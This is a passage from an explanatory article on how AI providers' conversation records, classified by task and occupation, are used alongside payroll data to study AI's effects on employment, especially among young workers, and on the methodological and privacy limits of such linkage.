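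OpenAI's researchers distinguish "asking" for information from "doing", where the user requests a finished output. Doing made up about 56% of work messages in the 2025 study. According to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, it was still more than twice as common at work as elsewhere in the second quarter of 2026. Doing does not necessarily replace the user's work, because it includes modifying text the user wrote, which accounted for two-thirds of writing requests.

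Tomlinson and colleagues warn against inferring job losses from any such split. Cash machines took over a core task of bank tellers, but the number of tellers rose because branches became cheaper to run and banks opened more of them.

### What the labels add to payroll data

Brynjolfsson and colleagues combined the index with the ADP payroll records, in which young workers' employment had fallen behind in AI-exposed occupations. For each age group, they regressed the change in each occupation's employment from November 2022 to June 2026 on replacing use, assisting use and overall use together, each scaled to a standard deviation of 1. A coefficient of −0.098 on replacing use means that employment grew 9.8 percentage points less in occupations where replacing use was one standard deviation higher.

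| Age | Replacing use, March 2025 release | Replacing use, later releases | Assisting use, March 2025 release | Assisting use, later releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22–25 | −0.098 (0.018) | −0.084 (0.014) | +0.016 (0.021) | −0.010 (0.019) |
| 26–30 | −0.036 (0.013) | −0.041 (0.011) | +0.010 (0.019) | −0.002 (0.015) |
| 35–40 | −0.014 (0.011) | −0.018 (0.008) | +0.004 (0.014) | −0.012 (0.010) |
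| 41–49 | −0.008 (0.010) | −0.008 (0.008) | +0.024 (0.010) | +0.024 (0.008) |
| 50 and over | −0.006 (0.009) | −0.004 (0.007) | +0.015 (0.008) | +0.014 (0.006) |

The figures in brackets are standard errors. Among the youngest workers, replacing use is strongly linked to employment in both sets of releases, and the link weakens with age. Assisting use has no clear link with the youngest workers' employment, and its coefficient changes sign between the releases. Among workers over 40, assisting use is associated with small employment gains. Overall use has no clear link with young people's employment (−0.029, standard error 0.018), so how people use AI predicts young people's employment better than how much they use it.

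This is useful evidence, because neither interest rates nor remote work would obviously hit the occupations where people delegate whole tasks to Claude. But the index describes use in 2025 and 2026, and much of the fall in employment came earlier. Firms may have stopped hiring juniors first and given their work to Claude afterwards. A general hiring freeze could also produce the age pattern. These regressions do not control for education, and doing so halved the gap between the most and least exposed occupations in the main analysis.

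The change from −0.098 to −0.084 is hard to interpret because the data's coverage changed over the same period. The March 2025 release covers only the consumer application, while the later ones add business traffic, where use that replaces human work is much more common.

Low counts are another difficulty, because a low replacing share may be calculated from few chats. Brynjolfsson and colleagues charted occupations separately if all their tasks fell below the minimum count. Among the rest, occupations with a low replacing share also tend to appear in few chats of any kind. The average occupation in the group with the lowest share accounts for 0.05% of Claude conversations, compared with 0.73% in the group with the highest. The charts looked similar when the researchers dropped occupations with little use.

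### Dividing chats among occupations

The index assigns conversations to tasks, but payroll data describe occupations, and many occupations share similar tasks. Suppose 1% of chats concern preparing budgets, and two occupations do this work, one with 100,000 workers and the other with 900,000. The researcher has to decide how to divide the 1% between them.

| | Occupation with 100,000 workers | Occupation with 900,000 workers |
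|---|---|---|
| Equal split: share of all chats | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Equal split: share per 100,000 workers | 0.5% | 0.056% |
| Split by employment: share of all chats | 0.1% | 0.9% |
| Split by employment: share per 100,000 workers | 0.1% | 0.1% |

An equal split makes the smaller occupation look nine times as AI-intensive per worker. Splitting the same data by employment makes the two identical, because it assumes that every worker uses AI for the task equally often. If small occupations lost jobs for other reasons, the equal split would create a link between AI use and job losses. For some of their charts, Chin and Richmond give each shared activity to the occupation with the greatest weight, which would leave one of the two with no chats.

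Researchers must also choose how to count a chat that covers several tasks. Tomlinson and colleagues found about three user goals in an average chat and weighted them equally, however much of the chat each took up. Handa and colleagues assigned one task per chat, but got very similar results when they allowed several.

Any rule that assigns AI use to occupations by task will be wrong if the people asking have other jobs. Chin and Richmond analysed more than 800,000 work messages from ChatGPT users in eight groups of occupations, such as sales, design and engineering. They classed 61.5% of the messages as generic, such as emails that anyone might write. Of the rest, 43.5% concerned tasks that belong to another occupation, and for designers the share was 75%. There was a similar mismatch in Anthropic's June 2026 survey, where managers made up 23% of respondents but management tasks made up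 only 4% of sessions.

Whether to classify AI use by task or by the user's stated job depends on the question. If a salesperson analyses customer data with ChatGPT instead of sending it to an analyst, the user is in sales but the lost work may be the analyst's. Task labels therefore better indicate whose work AI is doing, while stated jobs better indicate who is using it. A study that regresses an occupation's employment on its AI use should specify which of these it measures and report results using both classifications.

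### What the records leave out

The published records don't identify users' employers, so outsiders can't use them to check whether firms that use more AI hire fewer people. Companies can check this for themselves. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that junior roles made up a smaller share of the company's technical hiring as the use of AI agents grew, and that output per employee rose as individual employees adopted new tools. But the study covers only one company, an AI developer, and has no comparison firm. In interviews for Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), people at 58 companies described few layoffs but reduced hiring. That matches the payroll data, although all 58 companies were Claude customers.

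The records start too late for researchers to test whether occupations that now use AI heavily were already declining before people started using it. The Anthropic index begins in December 2024, Microsoft's sample in January 2024 and OpenAI's classified messages in May 2024. In practice, researchers treat usage as a fixed score for each occupation, much like an exposure score.

Each provider's records cover only its own users, and sometimes only some of them. Chatterji and colleagues excluded business, enterprise and education accounts, where much use at work takes place. If employers buy ChatGPT for their staff, work messages move out of the consumer data, and use at work may appear to decline as it becomes more established.

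Finally, Chin and Richmond point out that the records don't show whether anyone used the output, how much time it saved, or whether the user could have done the task without AI. A recession could also raise AI use even if AI caused none of the layoffs, because people who lose their jobs ask for help with CVs and cover letters.

### Disclosures and links that would help

Some improvements need no personal data. Providers could publish monthly totals alongside shares, and run the old and new classifiers on the same conversations whenever they change models, as Appel and colleagues did. Chatterji and colleagues classified 100,000 messages from WildChat, a collection of conversations that users had agreed to have published, and released the results. If Anthropic, Microsoft and Google classified the same messages and released their results, outsiders could tell how much of the difference between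 providers comes from the labels and how much from the users.

Linking these records to people's jobs and employers requires more protection. Providers' rules already limit what researchers can use. Anthropic's privacy policy allows analysis of aggregated, anonymised conversations. OpenAI's researchers left out minors, deleted chats and people who had opted out of model training, and they never saw the text of any message. Legal and privacy constraints prevent Microsoft from releasing conversations, but it publishes its scores for activities and occupations.

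Chatterji and colleagues showed that a link is possible within such limits. They used a data clean room, a system that runs approved calculations on two private datasets without letting either owner see the other's records. An outside company supplied job categories, compiled from public sources, for about 130,000 users. Six of the paper's authors and the outside partner had to approve each query, and the system returned results only for groups of at least 100 people. The outside company deleted the job data when the study ended.

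The minimum group size limits what such a link can show. Payroll research on young workers compares about 600 occupations and six age groups, or about 3,600 combinations. If 130,000 users were spread evenly, each combination would have about 36, and the clean room would suppress every combination. Such a study would need at least 360,000 users, and far more in practice because occupations differ so much in size. Researchers could combine occupations into broader groups, but would lose detail.

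Surveys are another way to link usage records to information about users, because respondents can agree to it. In April 2026 Anthropic launched a monthly survey of Claude users, and its June report matched about 9,700 respondents to a sample of their own sessions. Respondents with more replacing use were more optimistic about their pay and job security. The sample is far from typical, since about 30% of respondents work in computing and only 12% are women. Asking about employers' size and recent hiring would make the survey more useful for studying jobs.

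The most valuable link would be between AI providers' business accounts and payroll records, matched inside a clean room. Payroll data that start in 2018 would cover the years before AI, which the accounts lack, and the accounts would show when each firm began using AI and how heavily. ADP hides its clients' identities from researchers, so a neutral third party would have to do the matching, and business customers would probably have to consent. Researchers could then compare the same firm's hiring before and after it adopted AI, though the match would not explain why some firms adopted it earlier than others.
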